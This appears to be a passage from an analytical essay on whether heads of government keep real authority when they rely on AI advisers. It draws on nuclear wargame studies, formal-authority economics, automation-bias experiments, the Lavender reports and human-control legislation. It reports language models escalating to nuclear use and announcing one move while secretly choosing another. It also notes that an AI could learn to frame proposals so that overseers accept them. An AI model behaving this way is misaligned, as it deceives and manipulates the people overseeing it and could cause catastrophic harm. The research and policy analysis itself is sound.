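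By contrast, Sahoo (2026), like Kulveit and his co-authors, expects leaders to lose control along with everyone else. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, he estimates that human capacity to govern would decline past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards. Those numbers come from a simulation of an imagined future, so they are weak evidence about when a real government might reach that point. None of the governments above has yet dropped people from its important decisions.

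### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can't easily observe rulers taking an AI's advice on war, so they have had language models play the leaders. In an early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors (2024) tested five models, each time putting copies of one model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 turns. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

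In a longer contest, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what it would do, and then secretly chose an action that could differ from its announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

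| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

The wins exclude games that a model played against itself. Each model's percentages are based on only 14 appearances, so Gemini's 7% is a single game. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a less extreme choice. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing.

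Jensen and colleagues, at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, got much milder results by asking single questions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model advised and how the prompt described the danger. Each model answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but chose to use them in less than 2%.

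GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference can't come only from the choice of models. Part of it comes from the number of turns. A game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of games. That is still far below 64%, and the rest of the difference probably comes from the design, since Payne's models had an opponent to beat, a reputation to protect and territory to lose.

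The answers are also unstable. Jensen and colleagues found that models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and that for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though the difference may partly reflect the two countries' actual doctrines. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Several refused to answer a direct question about launching nuclear weapons, but all nine in the study answered when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game.

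Fewer studies compare models with people. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and co-authors found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of students in four simulations. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions but only 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students about as often as the models did in the second round. The models justified their choices mainly by appealing to cooperation and stability, but they chose more severe actions as the simulations went on. A ruler who relied on such justifications could misjudge how severe the recommended actions were.

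These experiments show what advice a ruler might receive, but not whether he would take it. The models played the leader, with nobody to overrule them and no life or country to lose. A real ruler has his own fears and other advisers, and he has probably already made up his mind about some enemies. If he asked the same question five times and got both nuclear and non-nuclear answers, he might stop trusting the system, or he might remain in command and use the answer he already wanted as an excuse. Testing this would take experiments in which experienced officials receive the advice and make the decision, and Jensen and colleagues call for such research.

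### If a rival has the better adviser

Even a ruler who distrusts AI advice might feel he has to use it. His chances in a conflict depend on how good his plans are compared with his rival's. If the rival's AI system can predict his moves and find options his own advisers miss, he will lose ground until he has a system as good. He would also have to follow its advice at least some of the time, since he gains nothing from advice he always overrules.

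Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that every crisis offers two courses of action and one is better. The AI picks the better one 80% of the time and the ruler 60%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 44% of crises, and the AI will be right in about 73% of those. If the ruler always follows the AI, he chooses well in 80% of crises. If he overrules it in half of their disagreements, picked at random, he chooses well in only 70%. He should overrule it only when he has a particular reason to think he is right this time, so he would keep the right to decide but rarely use it.

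Payne's tournament gives this argument some support. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept showing restraint, its opponents learned to exploit this, and it lost every game it played against another model. Payne also cites research by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggests that nuclear threats backed by an automated system may be more credible, because people have less control over whether to carry them out. A ruler might then gain from delegating even if the machine's judgement were no better than his own.

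The argument assumes that everyone agrees on what makes one course better than another. In October 1962 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but President Kennedy chose a naval blockade. He then promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, while Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba. Both leaders conceded something, which no model did in Payne's games. An adviser could have estimated the risk of war for Kennedy, but deciding how much risk to accept to avoid looking weak required what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement. Payne largely settled that question in advance by setting conditions for victory in his games.

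An adviser can't settle a ruler's aims for him but can influence them without his noticing. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training gave GPT-5.2 a preference for avoiding escalation over winning, though he can't prove this from outside the company. If he is right, a ruler who asked that model how to win would get advice that partly served a different aim. Many people might prefer that aim, but the ruler would not have chosen it. Rulers also tend to state their aims vaguely. If one asks how to keep the country safe, the system has to assume how much money and freedom he would give up for safety and how much risk he would tolerate, and he may accept those assumptions along with the plan.

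Competition probably pushes rulers towards AI strategists less strongly than it pushes armies towards AI targeting. A drone unit can see within weeks whether its software finds tanks. A president may face only a few serious crises in a term, and luck affects how each one ends, so he can't easily tell whether his rival's adviser is better than his own. Even a long record might mislead him, since Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline but only two of six when there was a deadline. He may still buy such a system because he fears what his rival has. But if both rulers consult the same model, each can ask it what it would advise the other to do, which gives both a reason to depart from its advice.

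## Does the person who approves an AI recommendation still decide?

A ruler who follows a good AI adviser in nearly every crisis still has the right to overrule it. The claim that rulers would keep command assumes that this right gives them real as well as formal authority. Economists have studied when formal authority brings real authority, mostly in companies, where bosses often approve plans they have had no time to understand.

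### Approving without knowing

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a principal who has the right to choose a project and an agent who looks for a good one and recommends it. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. There are three possible results:

1. With probability E, the principal knows the projects and picks her favourite, whatever the agent recommended.
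2. With probability (1 − E) × e, only the agent knows them. He recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because some of the other projects would be disastrous and she can't tell which.
3. With probability (1 − E) × (1 − e), neither knows them, and they do nothing.

When only the agent is informed, he has real authority, although the principal could refuse his recommendation. Approving it is her best choice, and nobody has tricked her.

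Suppose an AI adviser is informed 90% of the time. If the ruler is informed about 80% of decisions, the AI's choice prevails in 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of them. If haste leaves the ruler informed about only 10%, the AI's choice prevails in 81%, even though the ruler signs the same documents in both cases.

This may matter little to him if the AI's goals match his. Aghion and Tirole call this congruence and write it as α, which in the simplest version of their model is the chance that both prefer the same project. If α is 0.9 and the AI prevails in 81% of decisions, the ruler would have chosen differently in only about 8% of all decisions. If α is 0.5, the share is about 40%. Davidson's contented leader has an α close to 1. But a ruler can estimate α only by looking into some decisions himself, and he has less reason to do so the more he trusts the AI.

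In the model, the principal chooses how much effort, E, to spend on becoming informed. If her favourite project is worth B, she can expect α × e × B from approving whatever the agent proposes, so being informed gains her only (1 − αe) × B. That is 75% of B with a mediocre agent (α and e both 0.5) and 19% with an excellent one (both 0.9). If her costs lead her to set E equal to that fraction, the mediocre agent's choice prevails in 12.5% of decisions and the excellent agent's in 73%. Progress in alignment could therefore move real authority from rulers to AI, because rulers would have less reason to check. That would be harmless as long as the AI stayed aligned, but a ruler who had stopped checking might not notice if the supplier's next update changed its alignment.

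An employee who expects the boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run firm gives its managers more people than they can supervise closely. This reason for leaving staff alone wouldn't apply to an AI system, which won't put in less effort when someone checks it.

### How haste and trust add up

The model also covers urgent decisions. Suppose an AI gives a ruler a plan for a crisis, and there is a 90% chance that it is the plan he would have chosen. If it is, it is worth the same amount to him for each minute it is in force until the crisis ends, and otherwise it is worth nothing to him. If his staff check the plan, they have about a 5% chance per minute of finding out which plan is best.

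If he checks for another minute, he loses 0.9 of a minute's value. He has a 5% chance of learning the answer and a 10% chance that the answer matters. If both happen, he gains the value of the right plan for the rest of the crisis. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.1 × the minutes left, so checking is worthwhile only if more than 180 minutes remain. If he trusted the AI only 50%, checking would be worthwhile whenever more than 20 minutes remained.

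This version of the model assumes that a wrong plan does no harm, but many wrong decisions by rulers do. A ruler should check for longer if a wrong plan could start a war. Even so, a ruler who reasons correctly will approve more plans without checking them when he is hurried and when his adviser has a good record, and many AI systems will both hurry him and have good records.

A ruler can still choose which decisions to look into. Aghion and Tirole remark that a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. Rulers have been selective in this way for centuries, and one who was informed about 95% of senior military appointments and no fishing licences would still be considered in command. His position would be much weaker if AI also chose which files reached him.

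His information may also be less independent than it looks. Suppose officials brief a minister on 80% of decisions, but three quarters of the briefings come from the same AI system that made the recommendation. He is independently informed about only 20% of decisions, so with e at 0.9 the system's choice prevails in 72% of decisions rather than 18%. He would not feel poorly informed, because he reads as many briefings as before.

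### Did kings lose power without noticing?

In the discussion under Davidson's post, Kulveit uses taxes to illustrate his point about the British king. Officials began collecting customs for English kings in about the 13th century, and the tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Early kings had a lot of say over the duties and could spend the money, but today's king has neither power.

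Another participant replied that kings lost their powers through open conflict rather than a subtle process. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed in 1649. His son Charles II accepted more restrictions to get the throne back, and James II lost it in 1688 after defying Parliament again. British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully only after the American colonies rebelled and the French executed Louis XVI. On this view, the AI equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the other countries then surrendering, which is much closer to the ordinary idea of an AI takeover.

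The reply is right about the largest powers. Kings lost the power to tax without Parliament, or to suspend its laws, after a civil war and an invasion. Other powers faded more quietly. Queen Anne was the last monarch to veto a bill, in 1708, though nobody abolished the veto. George I largely stopped attending cabinet meetings from about 1717, so ministers settled business without him. William IV dismissed Lord Melbourne's government in November 1834, but the new prime minister, Robert Peel, could not win a majority, and by April 1835 the king had to take Melbourne back. William had lost the power to choose his ministers without any threat to his life, and he found this out when he tried to use it.

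So the British case is good evidence that a formal right can outlast real control by centuries, but poor evidence that rulers don't notice losing that control. The kings also lost power to people who wanted it and who controlled the taxes that paid for the army, whereas Kulveit's AI systems need not want power.

The Frankish kings of the seventh and eighth centuries are in some ways a closer parallel, because they lost power to their own administrators. The mayor of the palace began as the head of the royal household and came to run the government and lead the army. Pepin the Short's family governed in the kings' names for decades before Pepin, as mayor, deposed the last of these kings in 751 and took the title himself. The kings probably knew what was happening, but by then they had no army or administration of their own.

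### Why leaders might not change the AI's goals

Davidson asks why leaders would not see the change coming and adjust the AI's goals. Louis XIV is a good historical example for his argument. Cardinal Mazarin governed France until he died in March 1661. The next day Louis told his ministers that he would be his own first minister and that they must sign nothing without his order. According to the traditional account, he checked his finance minister Nicolas Fouquet's figures with Jean-Baptiste Colbert, a rival of Fouquet's who knew where they were false. In September he had Fouquet arrested.

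In the model's terms, Louis raised E. He worked on state papers for hours every day and had an informant, Colbert, who wanted Fouquet to fall. A ruler who suspected his AI would need someone like Colbert who could tell when the system was wrong without relying on it, and would need to find that person before the last people with that ability retired.

A second obstacle is that the leader may not be entitled to change the goals. Kulveit expects governments' AI systems to serve institutions rather than the people who nominally run them. He argues that if the American government's AI is aligned to the state, no human will end up with real power, and officials will rubber-stamp what the AI produces. If it is aligned to the president personally, he argues, the republic is turning into a dictatorship, and he thinks both the state and its citizens would fight this. Davidson asks why AI that served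 the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. It might, and the people might do well, but the president would not be in command.

In a democracy, the rules that stop a president from making the army's AI obey only him would also stop him from adjusting it alone if he felt he was losing control. He would have to persuade legislators, judges and officials, some of whom might prefer the AI's decisions to his. An autocrat faces fewer legal obstacles, but officials who fear him may not tell him when something is wrong.

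### What people do with a machine's advice

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal approves only when approving is reasonable. People may also accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, even when they have good reason to doubt it, a tendency known as automation bias.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right and whether to describe the adviser as extensively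 tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of rounds. This understates how often they gave way, because they had no reason to switch when the recommendation matched their answer. If the recommendations were right about half the time, they would have differed from participants' answers in about half of the rounds, whatever those answers were. If nearly all the switches came in those rounds, participants gave way in close to half of them.

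Participants who knew very little about AI switched in about 20% of rounds when an algorithm advised them, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. People who had done well during practice also switched less. Telling participants that the algorithm was still in testing reduced switching by less than two percentage points, so a warning label does not seem to make people much more careful. Most heads of government have probably heard a lot about AI but never built any, which would put them in the middle group.

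Switching was sometimes the right choice, since the advice was sometimes correct. Among people with little confidence in their own ability, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose with knowledge of AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%. Horowitz and Kahn chose a task that fairly junior soldiers do, so their results are a better guide to an officer at a screen than to a president, who has more time and advisers but also far more decisions to make.

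Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found no automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played officials deciding which teachers should lose their contracts, and received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments, one of which used 1,345 civil servants. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not do this, perhaps because a scandal over child benefits had just made Dutch officials wary of biased algorithms.

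The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared trust in machines with trust in experts. An official who follows every expert and every algorithm would show no automation bias in their test, yet would still leave the decision to his adviser. A ruler worried about his own authority needs to know how often he approves bad advice, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

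Experiments with language models suggest that experts do this too. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's help. They had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and had learned to question its output. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice that half of the doctors received on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The trial had only 44 participants, and doctors may try less hard in a study than with a patient.

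*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports more encouraging evidence about training. It found that people from the US Military Academy had better calibrated views of AI than the general public and were less prone to automation bias. It also warns that this bias is only part of the risk, because senior officers can cause the same problem by how they organise work. An operator with 200 recommendations to clear before the end of a shift will approve most of them, even if he has been well trained to question them.

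Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders develop judgement by using it, so officers who defer to AI for years never acquire the judgement to overrule it. They also cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. That is well above what Horowitz and Kahn's results imply, and acceptance varies so much with the task that no single figure should be given much weight. The argument about experience doesn't depend on the figure, but it is hard to test until a generation of officers has grown up with these systems.

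Overruling an AI can also make decisions worse. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. A general could cite this as a reason to take the officer out of the decision, and on accuracy alone he might be right. A ruler who wants to keep real authority has to accept some worse decisions, much as people in the laboratory paid a control premium.

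### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known account of very quick approvals in war comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, on an Israeli system called Lavender that used AI to mark men as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war.

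One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He did dozens of these checks a day and felt he had "zero added-value as a human". According to the sources, the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

The Israeli army denied this. It said it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the system. But several officers gave him similar accounts, and the army did not dispute that such a database existed.

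If the accounts are accurate, the officers had formal authority over each strike but almost no real authority. A 20-second check could reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not whether a man was a fighter, so E was close to zero on that question.

The officers' superiors had more real authority. According to the sources, commanders approved general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after a sample was checked, and decided how many civilian deaths to allow in a strike on a junior militant. They could have required an hour's review of each target, which would have meant far fewer strikes. The Gaza accounts therefore show how officers can lose real authority to a system, but they don't show that the people at the top lost it. The officers' loss of authority may have suited those at the top, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target has little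 time to object.

### Rules that ask for a human

American officials usually answer worries about AI by pointing to the human who approves. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions". But although the law makes commanders responsible for their strikes and the consequences, it does not explicitly limit where in the process they can use AI. This means a commander can be fully responsible for a decision that software effectively made.

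Whether the person approving a recommendation still decides depends partly on the software's design. Lyngaas describes a video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrates Maven, a targeting program made by Palantir. Maven finds possible targets and moves them into a workflow for commanders to consider. Stanley said that people used to do this across eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand. Each transfer gave someone a chance to notice that two sources disagreed.

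At a US House commission's hearing on AI in war on 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn argued that the presence of an approval button does not prove that a person is in control, according to Oliverio. Her point holds because a button records only that someone pressed it. The hearing could not establish how often American officers approve without checking, because none of the witnesses was there to speak for the armed forces. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch makes the related legal argument that commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians themselves, and can't properly do so if they defer to a system whose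 workings they can't see.

Recent proposals mostly require a human without saying what he must be able to do. In July 2026 three members of Congress introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. It would forbid an intentionally lethal strike by an AI-enabled weapon without "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop", according to *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office. The officer with 20 seconds would meet the second condition, and because of the word "or", he might not have to meet the first.

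Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a separate House effort to extend the rules to software that recommends targets and plans strikes, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons largely leaves out. At talks in Geneva in March 2026, several states pressed for a binding requirement of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the United States opposed fixed thresholds that could constrain its operations. A fixed threshold, such as a minimum number of minutes for each target, would make little sense for a gun defending a ship, but it would be easy to check, whereas a flexible standard is easier to satisfy only on paper.

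### Signs that a person really decides

Someone who approves an AI system's recommendations has real authority over them only if he has enough time to consider them, information that doesn't come from the system, and the power to refuse without ruinous consequences. If he has all three and the system is imperfect, he will sometimes refuse. The table compares four cases.

| Case | Time | Independent information | Power to refuse | Actual refusals |
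|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louis XIV and Fouquet's accounts, 1661 | Months | Colbert's checks | Yes | Yes, and he arrested the minister |
| Stanislav Petrov and the warning satellites, 1983 | Minutes | His own idea of what a real attack would look like | He could report a false alarm | Yes |
| A British monarch asked to approve a bill | Days or weeks | Some | In law, but hardly in practice | None since 1708 |
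| Officers using Lavender, as Abraham's sources described it | About 20 seconds | Almost none | Yes | Mainly when the target was a woman |

The British monarch has plenty of time and could be well informed about bills, but has no real authority over them, because refusing one would cause a crisis that the crown would probably lose. The officers, by contrast, could refuse but had no basis for doing so.

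Refusals are the easiest of these signs to count, but the count can mislead. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by how often superiors overrule their agents, and warn that agents may hold back proposals they expect to fail. Donald Rumsfeld approved every high-casualty strike proposed to him in 2003. He may have been rubber-stamping them, or the commanders may have known his limits and sent only what he would accept, in which case he had a great deal of authority. An AI system could learn its user's limits in the same way, and could also learn how to present a proposal so that the user accepts it.

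A reviewer can also refuse often without controlling much. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer refuses 30 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 19 good ones, for 49 refusals in all. A careless reviewer refuses 50 at random and catches only two or three of the wrong ones. Their refusal rates are almost the same, so to tell them apart, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong, either by investigating afterwards or by planting errors in advance. Airports already plant errors by adding images of weapons to the X-ray pictures that screeners watch.

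A head of government could run a version of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment on himself. Before reading the AI's advice, he would write down what he intended to do, and his staff would later compare his note with what he did. If he often changed his mind, and nearly always to the AI's choice, he would know that the AI had real authority over those decisions, and he could ask whether he had good reasons for switching. Having nothing to write down would be a worse sign. The United Arab Emirates' cabinet could easily do this with its AI Advisor, although no government is publicly known to have tried it.

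The power to refuse can also shrink over time. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without permission and the principal can stop him later at some loss to herself, so she intervenes only when she would lose more by letting a bad decision stand. Suppose a ruler's losses from an AI system's bad decisions are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and he loses 20 by reversing one while experienced officials can still take over. He will reverse the worst 80% of them. If the officials retire without successors and the loss from a reversal rises to 80, he will reverse only the worst 20%, although his legal powers and the quality of the AI have not changed. He may take the fall in reversals as a sign that the system is improving.

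## Do insulated autocrats face less pressure to delegate than democracies and firms?

A ruler who never hands important work to AI keeps officials who can still do it themselves. He can keep refusing only if he can stay in power while running a slower and less competent state. A ruler is insulated when elections, courts, markets and foreign enemies can rarely punish him for poor performance. If competition pushes people to give decisions to machines, an insulated ruler should feel the least pressure to do so, and he might keep humans in command long after democracies and companies had stopped.

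### Who punishes poor performance

Customers and lenders can punish a firm quickly. About half of new American businesses close within five years, so a firm whose managers refuse a tool that halves their rivals' costs may soon fail. Careless delegation can also ruin a firm. On 1 August 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, sent out millions of unintended orders and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The firm needed a rescue within days and merged with a rival the next year.

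Voters judge a government every few years, usually by its results and without knowing which office uses which software. They can still punish it for delegating badly. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 after the tax authority, partly guided by a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. Courts can also strike down an automated decision, and legislatures can refuse to fund a system.

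Armed forces have their own reasons to resist automation. In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz notes that fighter pilots dominate the US Air Force, which has been fairly hesitant about pilotless aircraft. He also blames bureaucratic resistance for the American military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. An autocrat could overrule such officers more easily than an American president could, unless he needed their support to stay in power.

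| | Who punishes poor performance | How fast | What restrains delegation to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm in a competitive market | Customers, lenders and shareholders | Months to a few years | Liability for mistakes, regulators, and customers who want to deal with people |
| Democracy at peace | Voters | At the next election, if they notice | Courts, legislatures, public opinion and reluctant officials |
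| Democracy at war | The enemy, and later the voters | Days to years | The same institutions, which usually defer more to the armed forces |
| Insulated autocracy | Hardly anyone outside the ruler's own circle | Perhaps not for decades | The ruler's own fears, and backers who would lose income |
| Autocracy with a strong enemy | The enemy, and officers who blame the ruler for defeats | Months to years once a war starts | The ruler's fear of losing control |

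Every autocrat faces some pressure from his own circle, but some circles are much stronger than others. The political scientist Jessica Weeks distinguishes dictators whose fellow leaders can constrain them from those who rule alone. According to a review of her book by H-Diplo/ISSF (2016), she generally classes China after 1976 as a "machine", a regime in which other senior figures constrain a civilian leader. China's leader may have become more insulated since then, because he has removed many of the people who could have constrained him.

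### Why an autocrat can do without better government

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, sets out selectorate theory, the best-known explanation of how bad rulers last. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support he needs to stay in office. He can spend money on things that benefit everybody, such as roads and courts, or on private rewards for the coalition. An elected president needs millions of supporters, too many to pay individually, so he has to offer decent policies, whereas a dictator who needs a thousand generals, police chiefs and party bosses can pay them.

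An autocrat's backers also have reason to stay loyal. A successful challenger would need only a small coalition too, and he might choose other people. If he filled a thousand places at random from a million eligible people, each current backer would have one chance in a thousand of keeping his privileges. Supporters of a defeated government in a democracy lose much less, since they can still use the same roads and courts.

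Suppose AI could run a country's licensing offices honestly, and that this would be worth $50 a year to each of 20 million citizens, or $1 billion in all. Suppose it would also end bribes worth $200,000 a year to each of the ruler's 1,000 backers, or $200 million in all. The country would gain a net $800 million a year. A leader who needed ten million votes would make the change, but a ruler who needed only the 1,000 backers would refuse.

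But under the theory, he might still adopt other kinds of AI. If a different system saved the tax office $100 million, he could give each backer another $100,000, while the elected leader could give each of his ten million supporters $10. An autocrat with a small coalition therefore has a stronger motive than an elected leader to adopt AI that frees money he can hand out, and a weaker motive to adopt AI that only improves public services.

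Many rulers have stayed in power despite governing terribly. Famine killed hundreds of thousands of North Koreans in the 1990s, yet Kim Jong Il ruled until his death in 2011 and passed power to his son. Robert Mugabe kept power in Zimbabwe through the hyperinflation of 2008. He lost it in November 2017 because he had threatened an important faction in his coalition. About a week earlier, he had dismissed his vice-president, who had powerful friends in the army.

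Such a ruler may even survive losing a war. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect leaders with small coalitions to put less effort into winning, because defeat mostly hurts people whose support they don't need. Saddam Hussein lost the Gulf War in 1991 and faced uprisings in most of Iraq's provinces, but he ruled for another 12 years, until an invasion removed him. A ruler like him can therefore survive losing a border war, but still has to fear an enemy strong and determined enough to overthrow him.

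### Why he might delegate more

In the title of a 2016 CNAS commentary, Horowitz asked whether the terrorist group ISIS, democracies or autocracies would want AI weapons. In a 2018 article, he identifies reasons for nearly every kind of regime to want AI in its armed forces. Democracies can use it to put fewer soldiers at risk and to lighten the burden of war on the public. Autocracies don't trust their people, so they like the idea of giving some military decisions to algorithms and relying less on human fighters. Rich countries with small populations, whatever their politics, struggle to recruit soldiers and would like to buy machines instead.

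Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) points out that autonomous weapons never need a pay rise, so an autocrat who used them could spend less on buying loyalty. Selectorate theory suggests how he could use the savings. If machines replaced 400 of a ruler's 1,000 backers, each of whom cost him $1 million a year, he could keep the $400 million or use it to raise the other 600 to about $1.67 million each. Either way, his winning coalition would be smaller and none of its remaining members would be poorer.

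However, the remaining 600 would notice what had happened to their colleagues and could expect the next generation of machines to replace some of them. They might act while the ruler still needed them, as Idi Amin did once Obote had begun to sideline him. The danger is greatest during the transition and gives a cautious ruler a reason to automate in small steps or not at all. The post on Duck of Minerva concedes that people may eventually rise up against constant surveillance and terror. But it predicts that some rulers with enough natural resources, foreign aid and technology could survive by automated violence, and that their example would attract others.

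Autocrats also face fewer legal limits. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that China's armed forces face fewer legal and ethical restrictions than Western ones and might therefore use immature but useful systems earlier. The article is a short commentary by a doctoral student, and it infers from doctrine what China would do. Chinese experts were more cautious than this argument suggests. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI, about a third of them by people affiliated with the armed forces. Many of the writers did not want to use untrustworthy AI in war because it might start or escalate a conflict, kill civilians or hit their own side. Their caution could have had practical motives, since hitting its own side would harm an army even if no law restricted its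 use of AI.

Bresnick also found, however, that Chinese strategists see AI as a rare chance to catch up with or overtake the United States. An autocrat with a stronger enemy has the same motive to delegate as a firm that is losing to the market leader.

### Xi's purges and his army's newspaper

China is the most important case here because its leader has few domestic checks and a very strong foreign rival. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, reports that by August five of the six other members Xi Jinping had appointed to the commission in 2022 were gone. The remaining one had made his career in discipline inspection and had never commanded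 troops in the field. By one estimate, permanent appointees held barely a fifth of the military's key posts and acting ones held nearly half.

Lim, who studies Chinese politics at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, argues that Xi is using both purges and AI to control an army whose competence he does not fully trust. Xi removes commanders he distrusts and hopes that machines will make up for their absence. Lim points out that Xi could have filled the vacancies at a single meeting of the party's Central Committee. His leaving them open suggests either that he accepts a less capable army in return for a loyal one, or that the commission has become ceremonial because orders now go through him and his personal staff.

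To find out what the army said about AI, Lim collected more than 145,000 articles that *PLA Daily*, the commission's newspaper, published between January 2018 and June 2026. (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.) He worked as follows:

1. He searched the full text of the articles for Chinese terms about AI, command and party control, which left about 57,000.
2. He used combinations of keywords and nearby phrases to find articles that explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander.
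3. He counted these articles year by year.

The count of assurances about human command rose about 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Meanwhile, the number of articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513, and the number linking AI to command roughly tripled. Most of the increase in assurances therefore reflects how much more the newspaper published on the subject. Its writers kept giving the assurance as enthusiasm for AI grew, but these counts don't show that they became much more insistent on it.

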